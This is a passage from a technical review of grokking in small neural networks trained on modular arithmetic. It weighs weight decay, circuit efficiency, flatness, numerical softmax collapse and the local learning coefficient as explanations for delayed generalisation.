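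which takes four neurons. A network with one neuron per sign combination, each with a bias of −1 and an output weight of ½ or −½, computes the same product with eight. If the penalty includes biases and each neuron has its best scaling, the squared weights add up to 16 in both networks. Weight decay has no preference between them.

### Why a rule can need less norm than a table

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the efficiency of circuits. A circuit is more efficient if it gives the correct answer a higher score, or logit, at the same parameter norm. Higher logits for the correct answer reduce cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. When two circuits both fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other lowers the norm while keeping the logits the same.

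Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new example needs storage, whereas a rule that is already correct needs no change. In Wen, Li and Ma's sign-multiplication task, the lookup table needs a squared norm of about 5.5 per example, against about 11.3 in total for the four-neuron rule, so the table is cheaper for two examples and the rule for three or more. (A memorising network that can output anything on other inputs would be cheaper than this table, so the true crossover comes later.)

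Varma and colleagues call the crossover the critical dataset size. For addition modulo 113, they estimate it at somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible sums. Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would use it from the start. They illustrate this with a simulation in which training adjusts only the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one wrong on the test inputs. The delay before generalisation disappeared when both tables were equally quick to learn. When the correct table was the less efficient one, the test loss never fell.

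"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured efficiency in real networks by training some on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large sets of correct sums. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same score, but the generalising networks did not.

Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, which they call ungrokking. They took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the sums. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. This threshold was the same for every weight decay strength they tried, as predicted, because the strength of the penalty doesn't change which circuit needs less norm. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because the network starts with the generalising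 circuit, so its failure can't come from not finding the rule.

According to the theory, the two circuits can coexist near the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six generalised only partially, with one reaching a test accuracy of 83%, for example.

Efficiency varied widely between random seeds, and the best memorising circuits were more efficient than some generalising ones. A result from Nanda and colleagues also seems to conflict with the theory. For addition modulo 53, their networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. They suggest that memorising so few sums takes little norm, so only stronger decay favours generalising. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of the decay should affect only how fast the network switches. If so, the runs with weaker decay may have been too short.

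Efficiency in this sense depends on a circuit's norm, not on how many parts it has. Two of the four attention heads in Nanda and colleagues' network seem to do little except amplify the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay kept the embeddings small and that the two heads make up for this. If so, penalising the norm added parts to the circuit.

### Weight decay as a threshold for each neuron

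To study why some neurons grow while others die, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer near the start of training, when its weights are small. A neuron's weights can be split into waves of different frequencies, with one set for each of the two inputs and one for the output. In the paper's approximation, each frequency evolves separately, and each of its three waves grows in proportion to the product of the other two.

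If the three waves are aligned and all have size x, then

rate of change of x = Cx² − λx

where C is a constant set by the data and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The wave grows only if x is larger than λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a wave that starts at 0.2 grows and one that starts at 0.05 dies out. The starting sizes are random, so no single value of λ separates success from failure. Stronger decay raises the threshold, and fewer neurons pass it.

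Wang and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 80% of all sums modulo 113, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | almost all fitted | almost all fitted | almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | fitted | not fitted | generalises well |
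| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were concentrated on a single frequency. The correctly labelled examples drove almost all of this growth. At a weight decay of 0.0001, the network learned the rule and also memorised the random labels, so generalising does not require a network to stop memorising. At 0.0005, the penalty on the extra weight norm needed to store the random labels apparently outweighed the benefit of storing them.

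The approximation holds for small weights and may not describe the whole of training. In a small test on addition modulo 7, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the approximation correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of those neurons.

### Is it enough for a network to be sparse?

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) found in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* that sparsity alone doesn't make these networks generalise. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. The pruned network generalised almost as soon as it fitted its training data. Pruned networks of this kind are called lottery tickets, after the hypothesis that a large random network contains small subnetworks that happen to train well.

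It mattered which weights remained after pruning, not just their starting norm or how many there were. Full networks with the same starting norm as the pruned one didn't generalise any faster, and neither did networks that other pruning methods had made equally sparse. Weights selected before about 25,000 passes through the data, when the original network had not yet generalised, did not lead to full generalisation. Deleting 90% of the weights was too much even after grokking.

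Minegishi and colleagues also turned a memorising network into a generalising one by removing connections without changing the remaining weights. These experiments show that much of the solution is in the pattern of connections. They don't show that weight decay produced this pattern because it was sparse, since the choice of which weights to keep already contains information from a network that had solved the task.

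Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, looked for sparsity in a less artificial task. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down. Hutchison and Yevick trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 ReLU neurons to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy bands. With weight decay and starting weights seven times the usual size, the network first memorised its 4,000 examples and later reached a test accuracy of about 83%. Without weight decay, test accuracy stayed at about 55%.

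During the transition, many neurons became inactive and the share of weights below 0.01 rose, most of all in the deepest layer. Hutchison and Yevick argue that a sparse final part of the network leaves fewer paths by which a small change in the input can lead to a wrong answer. But they didn't identify a circuit, and the share of small weights could also rise if all the weights shrank uniformly. Their comparison network without weight decay also started from smaller weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

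Another of their experiments suggests that the sparsity isn't necessary. When they added dropout, the network generalised sooner, but the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant.

### Several algorithms for the same sum

Networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two main methods. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues also described, multiplies sines and cosines to add the two numbers' angles on a circle. The Pizza averages the numbers' positions on the circle.

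The midpoint between the positions of 5 and 4 modulo 7 lies in the direction 231.4°. Doubling this angle gives 102.9° again, the angle for 2. A network can approximate the doubled direction with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The Clock instead needs multiplication, which attention makes easier.

The Pizza algorithm works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. For example, 5 and 4 have the same sum modulo 7 as 6 and 3, but the midpoint of the first pair lies at 0.90 of the circle's radius and that of the second at only 0.22. All the scores shrink by this factor, so a small error can change the answer. Networks compensate by running several copies of the algorithm, each on a circle with a different frequency. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network,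 its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

Stronger attention favoured the Clock, while wider layers made the Pizza more likely. Some networks may combine the two. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues leave most of these other solutions unexplained. Counting frequencies therefore makes sense only after checking that a network uses a circular algorithm.

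### The same algorithm with more neurons

Even when two networks use the same algorithm and have almost the same norm, one can use many more neurons than the other. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers on addition modulo 31. They measured the effective number of neurons in the first layer as

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

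where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector. If two neurons have length 1 and all the others zero, the result is 2.

Ordinary training with Adam gave about 154 effective neurons out of 256, and about 84 were nearly unused. Rescaling the first layer's gradients so that every neuron's incoming weights received a gradient of the same size raised the effective number to about 254, although the network still used the same Fourier algorithm. Its parameter norm and training loss stayed within a few percent of their previous values, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The gap was much larger in a layer with 2,048 neurons, where the effective number was 332 with ordinary training and 2,046 with rescaled gradients.

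The number of neurons a network uses depends on the balance between the gradient and weight decay. In these networks the penalty was part of the loss, so Adam pushed neurons with small gradients more strongly towards zero. Making the gradients equal keeps every neuron from shrinking to zero. In ordinary training, the network came to use fewer neurons during the delay before it generalised. Nearly all the neurons were in use when it first fitted its training data, but only about 59% to 67% were by the time test accuracy reached 95%.

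Because the length of a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights depends on how the neuron is scaled, Sager and colleagues also removed neurons one at a time and recorded the effect on the correct answer's score. By this measure, the effective share of neurons in use rose from 42% to 80%, so the difference remained but was smaller than when measured by weight length. The larger circuits were more robust to random deletion of neurons. The smaller ones could be pruned further and learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting unused neurons.

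The number of frequencies varies as well. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, generalising networks used two to five frequencies when trained with weight decay and five to nine when trained with dropout. The dropout networks' embeddings were also much less concentrated on particular frequencies.

Using fewer frequencies isn't necessarily more efficient. In the sum modulo 7, the right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency, by 0.80 per frequency with two, and by 1.17 per frequency with all three. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof by Morwani and colleagues that the network with the largest lead for a given norm uses every frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. The proof applies to sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs.

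The norm in that proof is the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths, whereas weight decay penalises the sum of their squares. Splitting one squaring neuron into eight equal copies leaves the sum of cubes unchanged but doubles the sum of squares. Weight decay therefore discourages spreading a computation over many such neurons, which may be one reason trained networks use only a handful of frequencies.

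## Does weight decay or flatness select the generalising circuit?

In standard experiments on modular arithmetic, weight decay determines whether a network generalises, and training for flatness without weight decay isn't enough. But networks can generalise without weight decay, even while their weight norm grows, so a small norm can't be the only thing that selects the generalising circuit.

### Relative flatness

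The main evidence for flatness comes from Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They measured it in the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score for each answer. Let W be this layer's weight matrix, wₛ its row s, and Hₛₜ the block of second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows s and t. Relative flatness is

κ = Σₛₜ (wₛ·wₜ) × trace of Hₛₜ

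If the layer has a single weight, this is the squared weight times the curvature. Despite the name, lower values mean a flatter solution.

For cross-entropy loss, they used a simpler upper bound:

‖W‖² × mean of (1 − Σ p²)‖φ‖²

Here φ is the feature vector for one example, and the inner sum is over the probabilities p that the network assigns to the possible answers. The factor 1 − Σ p² is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally probable. Multiplying the features by ten and dividing W by ten changes neither the outputs nor the bound, so this kind of rescaling can't distort the measure.

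Han and colleagues first tracked κ in two-layer transformers learning modular arithmetic. It stayed high while the networks memorised and fell sharply around the time they generalised. Every run used the same weight decay, so the timing is equally consistent with flatness causing generalisation, generalisation causing flatness, or weight decay causing both.

### Training away from flat regions

To test for a causal role, Han and colleagues subtracted a multiple of κ from the loss, so that training rewarded sharpness. The table gives the resulting validation accuracy. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class image dataset, and SST-5 is a set of sentences labelled by sentiment on a five-point scale.

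| Network and data | Ordinary training | Sharpness rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

All the networks fitted nearly all their training examples. When the researchers removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose to about the ordinary level. On CIFAR-10, κ fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.91 at the end of training.

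The recovery doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because other settings changed at the same time. On CIFAR-10, the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 and switched on weight decay. They made similar changes in the other experiments.

The lower accuracy before the removal is better evidence, since neither set of networks had weight decay at that stage. But the reward also grows with the size of W and with the network's uncertainty, so it affects both as well as curvature. The researchers had to cap the norm of W and fix the length of the feature vectors to keep training stable.

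One of their own runs is also evidence against low κ being necessary for generalisation. With a reward a tenth as strong, κ stayed high on CIFAR-10, but validation accuracy still ended only slightly below 78%.

### Flat networks that didn't generalise

Han and colleagues don't claim that flatness is sufficient for generalisation, so a flat network that fails to generalise doesn't refute them. Their theory also requires the features of the training examples to be representative of new examples, and they note that encouraging flatness does little to improve generalisation. A sharp network that generalises would show that flatness isn't necessary. Their interventions are compatible with the weaker claim that flatness helps without being necessary.

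In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested both claims on addition modulo 97 and 113. The networks were one- or two-layer transformers trained on 30% of the sums with full-batch AdamW. Harwani used five random seeds and nine values of SAM's radius ρ, and counted a network as generalising once its training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%.

None of the 180 networks trained with SAM alone reached that standard, but 198 of the 200 trained with weight decay (with or without SAM) did. The table shows averages for one-layer networks on addition modulo 97.

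| Training | Generalised | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 0.0017 | 27 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 0.16 | 15 |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 0.73 | 741 |

The SAM-only networks are strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation. The last row is evidence that it is not necessary either, because those networks generalised despite being much sharper than the memorising ones, even by the measure Han and colleagues used. With weight decay alone, κ was lower than without regularisation, as Han and colleagues would predict, but it varied so much between seeds that the difference may be due to chance.

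The two-layer networks are less informative. With weight decay alone, their largest eigenvalues averaged in the tens of thousands, but Harwani measured curvature at the end of training, when their average validation accuracy had dropped to 82% for one modulus and 88% for the other. Nine of the ten networks had earlier exceeded 99%, so the extreme sharpness may come from networks that had become unstable.

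### Flatness or confidence?

Harwani objects that relative flatness depends on how confident a network is. Suppose there are two possible answers and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9. Multiplying W by a positive constant changes the probabilities but never which answer is more likely:

| W multiplied by | Probability of the right answer | κ bound, divided by the original ‖W‖²‖φ‖² |
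|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.005 |

The network looks 37 times flatter in the last row than in the first, although it makes the same predictions from the same features. Han and colleagues prove something similar. When all examples of a class have identical features, the bound tends to zero as the last layer's weights grow.

Confidence also lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue under cross-entropy, so the objection applies to Harwani's results too. The SAM-only networks had no weight decay to limit their confidence, which may partly explain their extreme flatness. It would be fairer to rescale each network's outputs so that all the networks have the same training loss before measuring the curvature.

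### A hundred neurons or four, with the same trace

Harwani also compares memorising and generalising solutions in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using squared loss, which removes confidence as a factor. The task, taken from Wen, Li and Ma, is to multiply the first two of d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1.

The memorising solution is a lookup table with one neuron per training example, and the generalising solution has one neuron for each combination of signs of the first C inputs. In both, the active neuron outputs a number r, and its output weight of 1/r or −1/r turns this into the label. Changing r therefore doesn't change any of the network's outputs.

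With d = 10, C = 2, r = 1 and 100 training examples, a memorising neuron has ten input weights of size 1, a bias of −9 and an output weight of size 1, so its squared norm is 10 + 81 + 1 = 92. A generalising neuron has two input weights of size 1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of size 1, so its squared norm is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The totals are 9,200 for a hundred memorising neurons and 16 for four generalising ones. Most of the 9,200 comes from the biases. If weight decay doesn't apply to biases, the totals are 1,100 and 12.

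The trace is 12 for both solutions. On each example, the output's gradient has 12 entries of size 1: one for the active neuron's output weight, one for its bias and ten for its input weights. As in Wen, Li and Ma's comparison, the two solutions differ in norm but not in trace.

The largest eigenvalue does distinguish them, and by this measure the generalising solution is about eight times sharper. In the memorising solution, each example affects only its own neuron, so the Hessian has a hundred equal eigenvalues of 12/100 = 0.12. In the generalising solution, each neuron responds to about 25 examples, whose gradients agree in four entries: the output weight, the bias and the two relevant input weights. The curvature along this shared direction is 25 × 4/100 = 1. The other eight entries vary from example to example and give eigenvalues of about 0.25 each. As a check, the eigenvalues for all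 four neurons sum to 4 × (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 12, the same total as in the memorising solution.

Harwani's theorem compares the solutions at the same r, but weight decay would change r as well. So the table also includes the values at the r that minimises each solution's norm (r ≈ 0.32 for the memorising solution and r ≈ 0.76 for the generalising one).

| | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 4 |
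| Active neurons per example | 1 | 1 |
| Squared norm at r = 1 | 9,200 | 16 |
| Trace at r = 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Largest eigenvalue at r = 1 | 0.12 | about 1 |
| Smallest squared norm | 1,908 | 13.9 |
| Trace at smallest norm | 105 | 19.6 |
| Largest eigenvalue at smallest norm | 1.05 | about 1.4 |

Once weight decay has set the scale, the generalising solution is flatter as measured by the trace but still sharper as measured by the largest eigenvalue. The traces are equal only when r is held fixed, so their equality doesn't show that flatness and generalisation are unrelated during training with weight decay.

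### Why does SAM speed up generalisation?

SAM made networks generalise sooner when Harwani combined it with weight decay. The largest speed-up was about fourfold, for one-layer networks on addition modulo 97, where the average time to generalise fell from 11,169 passes through the data to 2,798. The best speed-ups for two-layer networks were 2.0 and 1.6 times. SAM computes two gradients per step, so a fourfold speed-up saves about half the computation and a twofold speed-up saves none.

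Harwani's explanation is that SAM makes the memorising solution unstable. Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate α can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue h is below 2/α. In a simplified version of SAM, the condition is that

h(1 + γh) < 2/α

where γ grows with SAM's radius. As weight decay shrinks the memorising solution, its largest eigenvalue rises, from 0.12 to 1.05 in the table. It can then reach a range where gradient descent would stay but SAM would leave.

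At r = 1 and at the smallest norms, the generalising solution has a larger h than the memorising one. Since h(1 + γh) increases with h, any settings that make the memorising solution unstable under SAM also make the generalising one unstable. With r = 1, α = 1 and γ = 2, the stability limit on h(1 + γh) is 2. The memorising solution is stable at 0.12 × 1.24, about 0.15, while the generalising solution is unstable at 1 × 3 = 3. In this case SAM would drive training away from the generalising solution. A different pair of scales could reverse the order, but the theorem doesn't show that training would reach such a pair.

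Harwani takes the stability analysis from Chang and Khanna, who argue that solutions with shared neurons are more stable. Their argument depends on the noise from small batches, because their condition for instability contains the factor n/B − 1, where n is the number of examples and B is the batch size. This factor is zero for full-batch training. Harwani's modular arithmetic runs were full-batch, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

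The measured curvatures don't support the stability explanation either. In one-layer networks, adding SAM to weight decay nearly always produced a sharper final network than weight decay alone. The speed-up is well documented, but its cause is unknown.

### Numerical errors that stop learning

Many experiments may need weight decay for a reason unrelated to simplicity. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks without weight decay often stop learning because of rounding errors.

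The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one scores 17 higher. The smaller exponential is then e⁻¹⁷ (about 0.00000004) times the larger, so adding it to the larger one changes nothing. The computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the right answer's score receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

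Scores grow this large because, once every training example is correct, enlarging the weights keeps lowering the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after networks fitted their data, the updates increasingly pointed in the same direction as the existing weights, most strongly in the output layers. Weight decay adds an update in the opposite direction, which shrinks the weights.

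They tested the explanation in several ways:

- Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further.
- Setting the right answers' gradients to zero partway through a successful run stopped the network from generalising any further.
- Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, a change they call StableMax, let networks generalise without any regularisation. The function is z + 1 for scores z of zero or more and 1/(1 − z) for negative scores.
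- Removing the part of each gradient that lies along the weights made networks generalise with almost no delay, and sooner than the best weight decay setting they tried.

In the StableMax runs, the weight norm rose substantially while the networks generalised. When the last method is used with plain SGD, each step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem the norm cannot shrink. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports modular arithmetic networks that generalised without weight decay while their norm increased.

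The networks trained with StableMax also seem to learn a mechanism much like the Fourier circuit that forms with weight decay. On addition modulo 113, their output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence superficial, and they didn't trace the whole circuit. But it suggests that networks can become sparse in frequency without weight decay to remove the memorising weights.

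Softmax collapse could explain Harwani's result. The SAM-only runs used the ordinary softmax with no weight decay, the conditions under which collapse occurs. If collapse caused the 180 failures, they show only that SAM doesn't prevent numerical errors, not that flatness doesn't favour the generalising circuit. Running SAM with StableMax and no weight decay would distinguish between these explanations.

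But numerical errors can't explain all the evidence that norm matters. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, networks that already had the generalising circuit lost it when trained further on too few examples. Those networks had weight decay throughout, and they kept learning but switched circuits.

### Generalising at a high norm

WanD, an optimiser designed by Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, can also reach generalising solutions with a large norm. It treats the weights like particles with velocity, friction and random kicks. It records the training losses the network reaches and pushes the network away from those it has reached often.

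On addition modulo 67, a one-layer transformer trained with WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay after fitting its training data. Its norm kept growing and reached about 175, whereas Zhang and colleagues largely removed the delay under AdamW by fixing the norm at 30. The WanD result shows that a network can generalise without a small norm, but not that the generalising circuit was inefficient, because the WanD researchers didn't measure how much norm a memorising circuit would need to produce the same scores. They tested WanD only on arithmetic and report that it is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation.

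Zhang and colleagues propose volume as a better explanation than norm. They estimated how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy, limiting the weights to keep the volume finite. For the two arithmetic tasks the networks could learn, the test accuracy with the largest volume at a given low training loss was higher than that of the networks AdamW produced while memorising. The advantage shrank but remained when they fixed the norm at 30.

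Fan and colleagues measured the basin around one solution at a time and found that it shrank as the network generalised. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the total volume of all solutions with a given accuracy. Both results can be true, because generalising solutions could occupy more space in total even if each has a smaller basin.

### The norm and the timing of generalisation

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks without normalisation layers on modular addition to test the effect of weight norm directly. For addition modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1, the networks generalised when their norm had fallen to about 55. This norm varied by only 1–2% when the share of sums used for training ranged from 30% to 65%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found similar norms at generalisation across five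 models.

A consistent value could mean that networks need that norm to generalise. To test this, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The networks generalised at every level between 85% and 115% of the usual value, but they took longer at higher norms. The time grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at generalisation, so raising the norm by 10% of its usual value roughly doubled the delay. In a run with a fixed time limit, such a delay can look like a failure to generalise.

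Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path. In an attention model without normalisation, the delay was about twice as sensitive to the norm. Layer normalisation changed the effect, because it makes the function the network computes largely independent of the size of the weights.

However, the norm's path isn't enough to produce generalisation. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes networks that were trained with an extra loss to build the task's true structure into their features. Some of these networks generalised early. The researchers then trained 15 networks without this loss, from the same starting weights and on the same data, and forced their norms to follow the same paths as those of the first networks, but none generalised.

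Avoiding overconfidence wasn't enough either. When the extra loss used a shuffled structure, the networks' confidence stayed at about 0.6 to 0.7, but none of the 20 runs generalised. This is a weaker test of the effect of confidence alone, because the shuffled loss also pushed the features towards a structure that was wrong for the task.

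## Does the local learning coefficient measure how simple a circuit is?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights, so it is closer to a description length than to a count of neurons or connections. LLC estimates fall as small networks generalise on modular addition, but they also depend on the networks' width and the estimation method's settings.

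### Volumes instead of curvatures

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Around a given minimum, let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^Λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where Λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the LLC as the number of bits needed to specify a setting whose excess loss is half as large. The table shows some simple losses with a minimum at zero.

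| Loss | Volume with loss at most ε | LLC | Trace of Hessian at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100x² | 0.2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 200 |
| x⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| x²y², with x and y between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ ln 1/ε) | 1/2 | 0 |

The LLC depends on how fast the volume shrinks, so 100x² has the same LLC as x² despite being a hundred times sharper. The last two losses both have zero curvature at the minimum, but their LLCs differ. The loss x²y² is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is shaped like a cross. The formula for that region's volume contains a logarithm, so the multiplicity is 2.

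If every relevant weight adds a quadratic term to the loss and the other weights have no effect, the LLC is half the number of relevant weights. This gives the LLC of the three small networks in the introduction, if only their non-zero weights can change. In the single neuron, only the product of its two weights matters, so the LLC is ½. The hundred copies have 200 weights, but only the sum of their products matters, so the LLC is again ½. In the lookup table, each of the hundred products matters separately, so the LLC is 50, although only one neuron is active on any example.

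Unlike the Hessian's trace, the LLC doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. In the earlier example f = uv, the LLC is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second setting is far sharper. More generally, the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. It therefore avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against ordinary measures of flatness.

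### Why Bayesian learning prefers a low LLC

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of choosing one. After n examples, it multiplies each setting's initial probability by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss on those examples, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum lose almost all their probability. The share left around a minimum with loss L* is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL*)·V(1/n). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

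F ≈ nL* + Λ ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. If two solutions fit 1,000 examples equally well and their LLCs differ by 2, the one with the lower LLC is about a million (1,000²) times more probable, ignoring constant factors.

Bayesian learning can assign more probability to a solution with a higher LLC if it fits the data better. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but an LLC 5 lower. With 1,000 examples, the extra loss adds 10 to its free energy and the lower LLC subtracts about 35, so Bayesian learning assigns it more probability. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and about 46, so the solution with the lower loss becomes more probable.

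The expected error on new examples is also approximately Λ/n, so a lower LLC means better generalisation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that "simpler" in this theory means a smaller LLC, not fewer parameters. These results hold as the number of examples grows without limit. With finite data, constant factors, including the curvature, also matter. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) warns that the asymptotic result doesn't by itself predict which solution Bayesian learning prefers on a finite dataset, or how training will proceed.

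### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Researchers can't measure these volumes directly in a large network. Instead, they sample weights θ near the trained weights θ*, with probability proportional to

exp(−tL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

They then average the rise in loss and multiply it by t. With γ = 0, the average rise is 1/(2t) for the loss x² and 1/(4t) for x⁴, which gives the correct LLCs of ½ and ¼. In practice, the sampler is usually gradient descent with random noise added at each step, and the γ term keeps it close to θ*.

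The γ term also changes the result. A direction with curvature h should add ½ to the LLC, but it adds only

½ · th/(th + γ)

to the estimate. If every curvature is far below γ/t, the estimate is simply t/(2γ) times the Hessian's trace, so it contains no extra information.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained network with different sampler settings. The results varied by orders of magnitude, so they keep the settings fixed and don't rely on the absolute values. One way to calibrate a sampler is to test it on networks without activation functions, whose LLC is known exactly. *From Global to Local* (2025) finds that samplers with adaptive step sizes do best on these networks.

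Estimates made during training can also be wrong because the network may not be at a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that if the loss is linear with gradient g, the usual estimate is −t²‖g‖²/γ. With t = 30, γ = 5 and ‖g‖ = 0.1, this is −1.8, although the true LLC is never negative.

Cai also tested an estimate that uses the variance of the loss and doesn't need a minimum as its reference point. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, random differences between batches accounted for 77.5% of the variance after 40 passes through the data. With this noise removed, the estimate dipped in mid-training and then rose again. The rise didn't show in the raw variance, which was lower after 100 passes than after 40 in every network.

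### The LLC during grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC in networks learning addition modulo 53 from 40% of the sums. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs, and were trained on squared loss with weak weight decay. The researchers averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, even though the estimates used only training examples. The Hessian's trace followed a similar path until the networks had generalised. The LLC then kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace began to rise.

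Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the directions that mattered became sharper. If so, the network got simpler as its minimum got less flat. But the LLC estimate can also fall when the true LLC doesn't change. For example, suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in a hundred others, and these change to 20 and 0.01. With their sampler settings (t = 30 and γ = 5), the trace rises from 11 to 21 and the LLC estimate falls from about 19 to 3. The true LLC stays at 50.5 because all 101 directions still affect the loss. The results for the 100 seeds don't show whether the true LLC fell or only the estimate did.

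### Which weights do the formulas count?

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of these networks. Each neuron has 106 incoming weights and 53 outgoing ones. Scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down can leave the function unchanged, so only 158 of the 159 directions affect the function, and the neuron adds half that number, 79, to the LLC. For a generic solution, in which the neurons have no special relation to one another, the total for 1,024 neurons is 79 × 1,024 = 80,896.

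Their formula for a memorising network assumes that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Only the 53 outgoing weights of each neuron count, so the LLC is at most 26.5 × 1,024 = 27,136. Their lower bound for the LLC is 2,782.5.

If these figures were comparable, Bayesian learning would favour memorisation, the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues argue. But the memorising formula leaves out two-thirds of the weights, which are free to move in the real network. The generic formula may also overcount, because a network that generalises may use fewer distinct neurons, each adding 79 to the LLC. Its LLC would be below 27,136 with 343 or fewer distinct neurons, and below the memorising network's lower bound with 35 or fewer.

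The generic value is too high for this task. There are 53² = 2,809 possible sums, each with 53 outputs, so the loss depends on only 148,877 numbers. If each adds at most one quadratic term, the LLC can't exceed half that, about 74,400. On the training sums alone, the limit is about 29,800. Since the experiments estimate the LLC from training sums, they can't confirm the generic value. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a reference value, and say a trained network's LLC may be lower.

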